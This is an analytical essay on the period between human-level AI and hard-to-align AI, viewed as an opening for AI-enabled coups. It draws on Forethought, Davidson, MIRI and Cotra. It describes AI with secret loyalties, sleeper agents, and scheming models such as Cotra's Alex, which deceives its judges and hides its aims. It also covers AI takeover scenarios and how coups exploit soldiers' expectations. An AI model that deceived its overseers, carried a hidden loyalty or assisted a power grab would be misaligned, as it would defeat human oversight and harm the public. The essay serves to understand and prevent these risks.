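# The window between human-level AI and hard-to-align AI as an opportunity for power grabs

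## What the window is and why its length matters

Artificial intelligence may become strong enough to help a few people seize power before it becomes hard to align, meaning hard to control reliably. The window is the period between those two points. It opens when AI can first do enough of the work that once needed many willing supporters, and it closes when the people running the AI can no longer count on it to do what they want. While the window is open, someone who uses AI to seize power runs little risk that the AI will act against them.

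The window lies somewhere between human-level AI, which is about as good as skilled people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its length matters because a longer window gives more people time to see the opportunity and act on it. It also gives everyone else more time to stop them, so a longer window is not necessarily more dangerous.

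### The basic terms

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed is how quickly it happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, measure takeoff speed by the time between the first AI near human level and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They also allow a different end point, when AI does almost all economically productive work.

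Operator alignment means that an AI reliably does what the people who control it want, whether or not that is good for others. A taxi driver is aligned with passengers in this sense if he takes them to whatever address they give without asking what they plan to do there.

A scheming AI has goals that nobody intended, and it hides them by behaving well until it can act on them. Testing may not expose such a system, because a capable enough AI might deceive its testers. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* treats this difficulty as central to the problem.

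A human power grab is an illegitimate seizure of power by a person or small group, here with AI doing the work of supporters. A sports club's treasurer would carry out a small power grab if he changed the locks and the bank passwords and declared himself president. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power in pursuit of goals their operators did not intend. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* describes it as a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems. The equivalent in the sports club would be if the treasurer sent the caretaker to change the locks and the caretaker kept all the keys.

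### The argument in steps

The case for expecting a window has four steps, which come from different authors.

1. A power grab needs capable AI. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this point in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can also control robots. With such AI a leader could replace the people who might refuse.

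2. It also needs AI that obeys. A president who knows that an AI is misaligned would be unwise to give it a robot army, as Davidson says in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with the podcast's host, Daniel Filan.

3. Capability may arrive before obedience becomes hard to secure. Davidson told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the likeliest scenario, in his view, is that AI is easy to align, with small hiccups. He was optimistic that developers could align human-level AI by studying its internal workings and attacking it with hostile tests, and could then use that AI to help align stronger systems, one step at a time.

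4. Takeoff speed sets the time between. If the window opens at one level of capability and closes at a higher one, its length is the distance between them divided by the speed at which AI covers it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord put a slow takeoff at years or decades and a fast one at months, weeks or days. Combining their idea of speed with Davidson's expectation about alignment gives a window that could last for years or be over within days.

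The third step is the most contested and accounts for much of the disagreement about the window. The fourth also has a gap, because Davidson's step-by-step method might work all the way to superintelligence. Alignment would then never become hard, and the window would stay open at any takeoff speed. Something else would have to close it, such as rules and safeguards that keep any one person from commanding enough AI to seize power.

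### Why obedience helps a usurper

AI developers and their customers want operator alignment. Filan observed that in the simplest version of a presidential coup, where military AI follows the president, the technology that makes the coup possible "is just alignment". Nothing has to go wrong with the AI. It would carry out the same instructions for a lawful leader, because operator alignment concerns whether the AI follows an order, regardless of whether the person giving it had the right to.

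Human subordinates often care about that right. Davidson's example is the United States military, whose members strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. A president who wanted their help with a coup would struggle to get it. Weapons, by contrast, have always been under their users' control, and the law has held the users responsible. If armies apply that arrangement to machines that replace soldiers, they lose the check that the soldiers provided.

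Training AI to respect the law or the public interest can use much the same techniques, with a different target. In a Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson recommended handing work over to AIs that follow the law and company rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, instead of AIs that simply follow a chief executive's or president's commands. The two kinds would behave alike most of the time, but differently when the leader gives an illegal order. A vague design may not specify what the AI should do in that case. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials buy military robots in a hurry during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots then carry out illegal orders that could enable a coup.

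Law-following AI has problems that plain obedience does not. Filan pointed out that the US Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force, and that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson granted that even a careful attempt to build today's law into AI might lock in too much. Forethought considered having AI defer to a committee in unclear cases, but objected that the committee could then stage a coup itself. These problems don't make the aim hopeless, since human officials handle vague law all the time. But a company could know how to make AI obey its operators while the question of what the AI should refuse remained open. That makes the window dangerous, since technical progress on alignment can prolong it.

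Step two is complicated because a usurper acts on what they believe about the AI. Researchers at Forethought argue that people who had unknowingly failed to align their AI might still attempt a coup with it, and that the coup could succeed for a time, until the AI systems seized power themselves. Only obvious misalignment would deter most plotters. Filan thought smaller doubts should be enough, because the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life and even a one-in-twenty chance that the AI has its own agenda makes a coup a bad bet. Davidson answered that companies may well accept a similar risk in their ordinary business, in which case making the AI loyal to the chief executive adds little to that risk. He conceded that a plotter would probably have to deploy the AI in the military faster than competitors did, and that a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to do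 that.

So it will probably be unclear when the window closes. AI could become dangerous to its operators some time before they stop trusting it, and power grabs attempted in that interval could turn into AI takeovers.

### How takeoff speed became a strategic question

The dispute about takeoff speed predates most work on human power grabs. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who expected a sudden leap. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named three speeds. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Writers have never used these labels uniformly, and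 a five-year takeoff is slow for Cotton-Barratt and Ord but moderate for Bostrom.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted that people had discussed whether slow or fast takeoff was more likely much more than which was better. They favoured slow takeoff for three reasons. Safety researchers would have time to work on the kind of AI that actually existed, instead of having to guess what it would be like. Concern would spread through society and might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work. Competitors would have time to catch up with the leader, which would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one. They concluded that people should push for slow takeoff where they can, but aim safety research at fast takeoff, because less total work would be done in that case and each addition would matter more. A later essay, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*,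 adds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it.

The point about the balance of power comes closest to addressing human power grabs, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord valued that balance mainly because it would allow more time for safety work and protect against one AI going wrong. The extra years seem less reassuring if the AI works as intended and the danger is the person giving it orders.

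In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a measurable definition of a slow takeoff: world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. AI Impacts compared this pattern with estimates of past world output and found only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC, when the records are sparse. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore break with nearly all of recorded economic history, though he gave it about a one-in-three chance.

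This definition is awkward for measuring the window because it describes how smoothly growth speeds up. A takeoff can qualify as slow and still be over in a few years. Growth figures may also fail to reflect the events that matter. Christiano pictured a fast takeoff as growth leaping to thousands of percent a year, and Yudkowsky objected that he expected growth to stay at about 5% until everyone suddenly died. A power grab could be similarly hard to see in the statistics, since it needs loyal machines in only a few important places and could happen before the world economy doubles.

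Davidson gave 80,000 Hours three reasons why human power grabs had received so little attention. People who thought about superhuman AI mostly expected alignment to be very hard, so AI takeover looked like the likelier danger. AI takeover also looked worse, because a human ruler might still do something valuable with the future. And a discussion of human plots could easily turn into accusations against particular people. Davidson credits Finnveden with taking up the subject anyway, along with Carl Shulman, who had been talking about it for a few years. The first reason depends on the third step of the argument, because if alignment is hard from the start, there is no window and it makes sense to concentrate on AI takeover.

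Forethought's April 2025 report treated human power grabs as a separate subject and focused on three risk factors: AI openly loyal to a leader, AI secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. It argued that the risk of a coup exists whether or not alignment succeeds, although what follows the coup may be very different.

### Three cases to compare

In the first case, the window is long. AI becomes strong enough for a power grab and stays easy to align for years, because takeoff is slow or because alignment methods keep up with it. A head of state would have time to automate an army and weaken the courts. Legislators would have time to pass rules, and rival developers would have time to build comparable AI. A long window could also help safety research. Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly improve safety work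 but cannot yet disempower humanity, though Carlsmith doubts it would last long. This period would probably overlap with the window, so AI could be most useful to safety researchers while it is also useful to a usurper.

In the second case the window is short, perhaps a few months or less. A common claim is that slow takeoff favours human power grabs, while in a fast takeoff a human power grab may turn into an AI takeover, since an AI that was safe to use when the plot began may be beyond anyone's control by the end. But Davidson lists a very fast takeoff as a factor that increases the risk of a human power grab, because it could widen the gap between the leading project and everyone else. These claims are compatible. A fast takeoff might raise the risk in each month but shorten the window, so the total risk could rise or fall.

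In the third case there is no window, because alignment becomes hard before AI is strong enough for a power grab. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, comes close to this view in an interview with Rodriguez. He says that whoever controls all the AIs will not need other humans, but that nobody can currently choose those AIs' values because the alignment problem is unsolved. *The Problem*, a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, goes further and gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

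That claim is about superintelligence, however, and a window requires only weaker AI that obeys for a while. A commenter on *The Problem* objected that its pessimism depends on very fast takeoff, and raised the possibility of about three years of work with near-human AI. Ruling out a window altogether requires showing that AI stops being trustworthy to its operators before it can replace their human supporters. Even then, some people might try to seize power with AI that only appeared loyal, and the AI would keep the power for itself.

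## When AI becomes strong enough for a small group to seize power

How capable AI must be for a small group to seize power depends on what a usurper's human supporters do now, so it helps to start with coups that don't involve AI.

### Why coups have needed so many people

Davidson described two kinds of coup in his AXRP interview. In a military coup, officers use their troops to replace the government suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, someone who already leads the government gradually removes the limits on their own power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. His main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the 20th century but was considered authoritarian by many people by 2020.

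Davidson takes his account of military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. He summarises a coup as a contest over what soldiers expect one another to do. Hardly any soldier wants to fight colleagues, so each tries to be on the winning side, which is the side most soldiers expect to win. An unpopular government can survive because each soldier assumes the others would arrest anyone who rebelled. If the soldiers come to assume that the others have accepted a new government, they will accept it too, even if most of them preferred the old one.

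Plotters therefore try to make the coup look as though it has already succeeded. They capture radio stations and announce a victory, without exaggerating so much that listeners stop believing them. They can also call the senior commanders to a meeting and tell them everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander has reason to think the others support it.

A minority can win a coup because soldiers who oppose it can't safely ask one another what they think. Davidson imagined a plotter with a tenth of the army who storms the main buildings and frightens key commanders into silence, even though most of the army may be against him. The plotter still couldn't do this alone, because he needs people to storm the buildings and run the country afterwards. Davidson said that one military government in Ghana became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back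 to a more democratic one.

An executive coup needs help from others, such as officials, legislators and voters. The leader has to offer them an ideology or some other justification, which limits how openly he can grab power. Opponents also get many chances to fight back. In Venezuela, for example, they once jailed the man who later became the country's autocrat.

AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, and Singh's theory implies it wouldn't have to replace all of them. Davidson thought a plotter could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The same reasoning is an argument against designing military AI to stay neutral. If soldiers knew the machines would defend the lawful government, they would have less reason to expect a coup to succeed.

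### Singular loyalty

Each of Forethought's three risk factors is a way to do without human supporters. Forethought estimates that if AI that surpasses top experts were as efficient as the human brain by 2030, companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock. A small group with such a workforce would hardly need anyone else. But some ways of seizing power require much less than this.

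Singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one leader instead of the law or an institution, probably requires the least capable AI. It is mainly an option for a head of state, who can claim a right to command the systems. In Davidson's scenario, tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces. The president insists that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, and points out that drones have never checked whether an order was legal. Critics object that he could stage a coup, but he has enough supporters to override them.

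A president who controls robot soldiers or police doesn't need a brilliant AI adviser to seize power, because the strategy is obvious. He doesn't need much violence either. He can start to ignore the courts and the legislature, and if people protest, he can order the machines to clear the streets, which human troops might have refused to do. The AI has to do the work of soldiers or police and follow orders reliably, which is technically demanding but doesn't require outwitting anyone. Opponents with equally good AI could not easily counter this, since they could not install it on machines that the government controls.

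The president could also build a loyal robot army openly. Davidson thinks such an army would go against the intent of the US Constitution, which separates and limits control of the military. But the framers did not foresee one, and he isn't confident that a line-by-line reading would show it to be illegal.

AI in government offices could help a leader even sooner, since it would need no robots. Forethought warns that loyal AI could make surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents much easier, and that this might eventually lead to an executive coup. Most of this work is reading, writing and sorting information, so AI could give a leader a large advantage well before machines could replace the army, although he would still need people to use force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders the executive branch to adopt AI that puts his directives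 first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him go ahead.

### Secret loyalty

AI with a secret loyalty appears neutral but serves one person or group. Secret loyalty matters most for the leaders of an AI company, who have no accepted claim to command an army and would have to conceal their actions. Forethought compares such AI to a human spy, but a company could derive a whole workforce from a few compromised systems. If those systems also helped build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems the military used. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

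Companies have long made weapons, but when Filan asked whether any had ever tried to turn them on its own government, Davidson knew of no case. He gave two reasons. Fighter planes are useless without soldiers, who are trained by the military and committed to the rule of law. Armies also buy from several manufacturers, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, the plotters would not need to involve its competitors.

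The need for secrecy makes this route much harder for company leaders than the president's route is for him. Today's AI systems have somewhat haphazard personalities, and Davidson doubts that anyone could give one a secret loyalty that was very hard to detect. Employees and outside testers might notice something odd. Even if they didn't, someone might invent a better test five years later and try it on a stored copy. He suspects that for most of a rapid, AI-driven acceleration in AI progress, a company that considered the idea would conclude that it might get caught. Superintelligent AI could perhaps find a way to avoid detection. He still expects secret loyalties to become feasible before scheming does, which affects whether company leaders would have a window.

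The plotters would also have to control the weapons. A company's general-purpose AI would probably not operate every drone itself. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems to run different equipment and interact in complicated ways, and it might be too difficult for one group to secretly control them all. Military contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already guard against foreign spies. He calls this a reason to hope that a coup by a company might not be possible.

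### Exclusive access

A few people have exclusive access when their AI is far stronger than that of anyone who might oppose them. This depends on the difference between the two sides, so no fixed level of capability is enough. An AI adviser that would have given a plotter a decisive advantage one year may be of little use the next, when judges, journalists and rival politicians have one just as good.

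Leaders of AI companies have the strongest AI by default, because their companies build it. A head of state would have to intervene heavily in its development to get the same advantage. Forethought expects access to the strongest AI to become more concentrated as development costs rise, or if governments merge AI projects. Once AI does AI research better than people, the leading project could pull far ahead. Its executives could then keep the best systems to themselves and cite security or productivity as the reason.

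Davidson was unsure whether exclusive access would be enough for a coup without loyal AI in the armed forces. He thought its most obvious use would be to plan how to get loyal AI into them. Otherwise the group would have to quickly build its own force outside the regular military, with few people and little equipment. He thought this was possible only if the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence are right. So with weaker AI, exclusive access mostly helps with other routes to power.

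AI may also take longer to become capable of planning a power grab, since Davidson expects it to become good at strategy later than at coding and mathematics. AI can learn those skills from quick automated checks of whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but a political plan plays out slowly in a complicated society, and it is often unclear afterwards which decision determined the result.

The window therefore opens at different levels of AI capability for different groups. A head of state who can openly deploy obedient machines needs the least capable AI. A company that relies on secrecy, or a group that relies on inventing new weapons, may need AI close to superintelligence. If AI became hard to align at a level between the two, the head of state would have a window but the company's leaders would not. AI could still pass through these levels in quick succession. Forethought notes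 that AI which speeds up its own development might gain all the relevant abilities at around the same time.

### The wait for deployment

Some ways of seizing power with AI become possible only once AI is capable enough and enough of it is in place. Even AI that could run an army poses little danger of a robot coup until the army has robots. Forethought points out that singular and secret loyalty both depend on institutions adopting AI. Hacking autonomous weapons also requires that those weapons have been deployed.

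As an example with invented dates, suppose that AI can do soldiers' work by 2030 but an army needs until 2035 to buy enough machines. If alignment stays easy until 2040, the route is open from 2035 to 2040. If alignment becomes hard in 2033, the route may never open, though the army could keep using the AI from 2030, which still obeyed. A usurper with older AI would be safer from betrayal but might face opponents with much better AI.

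A sudden improvement in software does not immediately produce a robot army, partly because of cost. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with large-scale production. Building factories, procurement and testing also take time, though very capable AI could speed up much of this work and military competition could make governments less patient.

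However, the army would not have to be fully automated. According to Forethought, a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when they could prevent other forces from intervening. Singh's theory explains this, because soldiers usually accept a coup when everyone else seems to be accepting it. A small number of obedient machines could take the important buildings, and human soldiers elsewhere might then accept the result for the same reason. A small group may therefore be able to seize power long before machines have replaced most soldiers.

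### What AI could do in late 2026

Forethought considers cyber offence one of the abilities important for a coup, and AI has improved at it quickly. The clearest evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute uses to test whether AI models can break in without human help. Unlike earlier test networks, it contains no deliberate weakness for the models to find.

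Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. The institute had reported the first success by any model on a simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April 2026.

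The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. Safeguards would be less of an obstacle to a power grab than to ordinary crime, since a company's leaders or a government might be able to obtain a version without them. The lack of defenders matters more, because a state would respond when it noticed an attack, and the institute's test didn't measure how well the model would cope with that.

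Another evaluation suggests that strong defences still help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. It scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cyber rating for models that can, among other things, attack hardened targets with new strategies when given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute considered its own results for both Astra models consistent with that rating, so evaluators may mean different things by "hardened".

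None of these tests involved a military system. Forethought worries that a small group could take over autonomous weapons and use them to decide a struggle for power. To do that, the group would have to break into networks that armed forces actively defend, keep control after those forces noticed, and then persuade everyone else that resistance was pointless.

Cyber tests also give some idea of how far the best AI is ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the strongest models in the AI Security Institute's evaluations. A later comparison found a smaller gap, though the institute warned that open-weight models might not match the most recent advances. Even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal at a critical moment, because less than eight months separated the first success on the weakly defended network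 from the consistent successes on Zero Energy.

Researchers have studied persuasion in more detail. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

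The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as canvassers did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that chatbots shifted views on immigration more than human persuasion did, by 0.203 scale points compared with 0.135.

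AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Among people the researchers contacted again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still larger than the human persuaders' effect, which was no longer detectable.

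This kind of persuasion would be of limited use in the military coup that Singh describes, because a commander deciding whether to object wants to know what the other commanders will do, not facts about government policy. Changing people's opinions also may not change their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but that its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were not correlated.

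Persuasion would matter more in an executive coup, where a leader needs public support for years. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence, because they can decide which positions it argues for. The effect of a single conversation wears off, but people who use the same AI every day could hear its arguments repeatedly.

### The case that institutions would hold

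Sceptics can point out that military coups are very rare in mature democracies, as Davidson told AXRP. Singh describes the American military's shared opposition to breaking the law as a strong defence in itself. Donald Trump ran into friction with the military when he wanted its help to deter protests. A president who asked for an army of personally loyal robots would presumably meet resistance from officers, legislators and judges, and the request would alert others to the danger. Forethought itself expects close scrutiny of military AI and pressure to make it follow the law.

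The record is worse for executive coups. Davidson mentioned Hungary, where the government has gradually removed checks on its power, as well as Venezuela. A leader can present each step as legal, and officials may never face a clear choice between the leader and the law. A government could adopt obedient AI in the same way, through a series of purchases that each have a reasonable military or administrative purpose.

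The sceptics' evidence also comes from institutions staffed by people. It gives good reason to expect resistance while people still decide what AI to buy and whom it should obey, but it is a poor guide to what would happen once machines replaced the people who might refuse. Much therefore depends on whether institutions object at the time of purchase, when the danger is still hypothetical and a foreign rival may seem a more urgent threat.

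Ghana suggests another obstacle. Soldiers there took power but could not govern a society that had stopped cooperating. A usurper with robot soldiers could have the same problem until AI could also replace officials, engineers and other workers, which would require much more capable AI than taking a few buildings would. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace them. Before then, a small group might be able to seize power with AI but still need other people to keep it.

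Davidson considers autocracies such as China and Russia to be at very high risk because their leaders have already completed half or more of the steps in an executive coup. These leaders wouldn't have to defeat independent courts or an opposition before deploying loyal AI. The same AI could therefore make a power grab possible in one country years before it did in another.

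## When AI becomes hard to align

The window closes when the people running an AI can no longer find or fix the failures that would make them lose control. It can stay open after the AI first fails them, because current models already overstep limits that their operators expect them to respect, and a usurper could tolerate some of that, just as plotters have always had to work with careless or half-hearted officers.

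### Why stronger AI may be harder to align

Developers train today's AI models partly by having people rate the models' answers and rewarding the highly rated ones. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that the method breaks down completely once AI works on problems whose solutions people aren't smart enough to follow. MIRI quotes OpenAI, which wrote in 2023 that humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. Someone using AI to seize power would have the same problem. He could see whether a robot was guarding the gate he assigned it, but he probably couldn't verify that a plan to rebuild the army's software would leave him in charge.

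Training a model to win human approval can also reward deceit. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only the obvious precautions. It trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks. Magma's staff make systematic mistakes when they judge Alex's work, so Alex sometimes scores higher by misleading them than by being honest. Once Alex understands that it is being trained and how its judges think, its best strategy is to look safe at all times and manipulate them when that raises its score. If Magma catches Alex trying to seize control and penalises it, Alex may only become more patient. Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not if the scenario's assumptions hold. Those assumptions are deliberately simplified, and Cotra expected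 slower progress in reality, with more specialised models and years of experience with earlier ones.

Tests become less informative when a model can recognise them. Crash tests are good evidence about cars because the tested car is almost identical to the one on the road and behaves the same whether or not engineers are watching. MIRI compares testing a superintelligence to giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching, which reveals nothing about what they would do with real power. Developers can set up fake opportunities to misbehave, but smarter models are harder to fool with them. Looking at how the model thinks may not help for long either. MIRI warns that if developers reject models whose thinking looks dangerous, they may drive that thinking out of sight and lose their warning signs.

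AI may also build its own successors. The goals of each generation would then depend partly on the honesty of the one before, and people would have less time to check the work. An unnoticed fault could spread as secret loyalties do in Forethought's scenarios, but without anyone having planned it. MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI to align superintelligence. Davidson's step-by-step plan relies on each generation being trustworthy enough to help align the next, and if each one is, AI could do far more checking than people could. AI-built successors could therefore make alignment harder or easier, depending on whether the first generation to do the work is honest.

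### Imperfect, hidden and catastrophic failures

"Hard to align" can refer to three thresholds. An AI is imperfectly aligned if it sometimes does things its operators don't want. Its failures are hard to detect if the operators' tests and monitoring would probably miss them. They could be catastrophic if the AI has enough ability and access to take power for itself.

The window closes once an AI could have goals its operators can't detect and enough power to act on them. Imperfect alignment alone doesn't close it. If a usurper's robots occasionally go to the wrong building, he can see the mistake and correct it. Hidden failures are more serious, but an AI with secret goals and little power can do only limited damage.

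AI can get that power from people as well as from its own intelligence. A president who dismisses his officers and puts AI in command of the army gives it power it might never have gained on its own. A model that is fairly safe in a company's offices could be catastrophic in that role. A power grab may therefore close the window sooner for the person who attempts it.

It also matters whether AI becomes willing to plot against people before or after it becomes able to defeat them. In the discussion that followed *The Problem*, one critic saw no strong reason to expect both at about the same level of capability, since individual humans are clever enough to plot but not to overpower humanity. If AI became willing to turn on people only long after it had surpassed them, people would have very capable AI that was still on their side. If it started plotting while it was weak, developers could catch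 it and test remedies.

The first of these cases is the window a usurper could exploit. In the second, early AI would be unreliable, but developers who learned from its failures might then build AI that obeyed. An early failure therefore doesn't prove that the window has closed for good.

Yudkowsky replied with a story about raising a dragon in a city. Its owners can learn from it while it is small, but those lessons have to work the first time on a dragon that can burn the city down. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow. He supposed that 24 things change between AI that can't kill its makers and AI that can. Developers might notice 12 of them from early signs and foresee another 6. The last 6 would surprise them, and if a third of their solutions then failed, everyone would die.

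The critic accepted that there is always some risk in moving from one situation to the other, but not that the move would probably fail. He compared it to using a machine in Australia that was built in America, which usually works. He also doubted that so many things would change at once, because machine learning normally has few sudden jumps. He thought it mattered most whether the AI was already working against its makers when it became powerful enough to win. If it wasn't, he saw much less reason to expect things to go wrong at that moment.

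### Where people expect the difficulty to begin

Kokotajlo comes closest to the view that there is no window. If nobody can choose an AI's values, a usurper would be handing power to something he doesn't control. MIRI's arguments also support this view, since it believes training changes how AI behaves on the surface without instilling the goals developers want. It compares this to training a tiger not to eat you, where the tiger learns which behaviour brings which results but doesn't come to share your wish to stay alive.

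However, circus tigers can perform for years, and even if training produces only surface obedience, the AI might obey long enough for a usurper to carry out a coup. The trouble would come later, when the AI was smart enough to see that it no longer needed him. MIRI's essay doesn't try to settle whether surface obedience would last that long.

Christiano holds an intermediate view, that alignment is manageable near human level and may become hard well beyond it. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for training than evolution is, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. People who expect training to fail often cite evolution, which produced humans who don't care about spreading their genes. Christiano thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of these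 humans carefully ran the breeding, it might fail only at a level very far beyond that range.

Another participant in the discussion of *The Problem*, who held a similar view, gave about a 60% chance that AI won't scheme, in the vast majority of situations, until somewhat after it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35% chance that this happens and that people also have enough time to successfully hand alignment work over to such AI. He wasn't estimating the chance that there is a window for power grabs, but 60% is a rough estimate of it, because Forethought's analysis of coups starts from AI that surpasses top experts in the relevant fields.

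Cotra also expects ordinary training to fix everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or models deleting a company's code, because companies can't sell models that do these things. But Alex already deceives its judges in the laboratory when that benefits it. An operator would see a reliable product and might think the window was open, even though the AI's good behaviour depended on humans staying in control.

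Davidson thinks alignment may remain manageable throughout, in which case the window would never close because of alignment difficulty. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a participant who is apparently the philosopher William MacAskill puts existential risk from AI at 1–10%. He wants efforts to prevent AI takeover to avoid worsening other dangers, including human coups. His low estimate could reflect confidence that people will respond sensibly to warnings, as well as confidence that alignment is tractable. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively soon.

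Estimates range from 1% to more than 90%, which is too wide a spread to average into a date when the window will close. They differ this much because people disagree about what kind of problem alignment is, and experience with current models has not settled that disagreement.

### Whether human-level AI would last long enough

Even easily aligned human-level AI would be of little use to a usurper if something much stronger replaced it within a few weeks. MIRI expects this stage to be short because it sees nothing special about the human level of ability. Humans are a young species whose brain size was limited by the birth canal, while developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips. In the game of Go, AI progressed in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay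 at the level of the best human scientists for long, and that once AI can do something at all, it very soon does it far better than people.

Critics found this last claim exaggerated. Chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s but took about 40 years to become vastly better. Go programs played reasonably well by 2009, about 8 years before they were far better than any person. AI has also been able to write essays and code for years, and it wasn't vastly better than people when it started. A defender of the essay replied that the important threshold is when a machine becomes good enough for a particular job, because it is then faster and cheaper than a person and never gets tired. But he agreed that the passage was overstated, and suggested saying instead that within a handful of years people usually can't compete.

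A few years would be a substantial window. The critics wanted the essay to discuss this period because they thought people could use it to study AI and prepare for superintelligence. One said three years of near-human AI would make an AI takeover seem about a third as likely. The defender wasn't sure three years would change the essay's conclusion, and Yudkowsky doubted that even two extra years of testing would save the companies' plans.

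The two sides were arguing about whether that period would be long enough to make superintelligence safe. A coup is a much smaller project, so three years could be too short to align systems far beyond human ability but long enough for a head of state to buy obedient machines and use them to carry it out. MIRI could therefore be right that superintelligence won't be made safe in time, and there could still be a window for a power grab before it arrives.

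AI may also reach human level in different skills at different times. MIRI expects weaker AI to have a strange mix of abilities, some below human level and some above it. An AI could become very good at deception before it could run a ministry, and then the window for seizing a whole state might never open. Or it could learn to fight long before it could deceive anyone, which would give a military usurper more time.

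### Whether secret loyalties come before scheming

Secret loyalty and scheming both require an AI to hide a goal from people who are looking for it, but only in secret loyalty has someone put the goal there on purpose. If Davidson is right that secret loyalties will become feasible before scheming does, a company's leaders may have a period when they can plant a hidden loyalty in their AI with little risk that it is also hiding a goal of its own from them.

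Davidson told AXRP that a scheming model has to work out by itself what its situation is, how to pass tests it has never seen, and when to act. People who want to create a secret loyalty could instead set a million very capable AIs to work on the same problems and train the model to use their answers. He compares this difference in effort to the difference between what he could figure out in a few seconds and what a large civilisation could discover through a concerted research programme.

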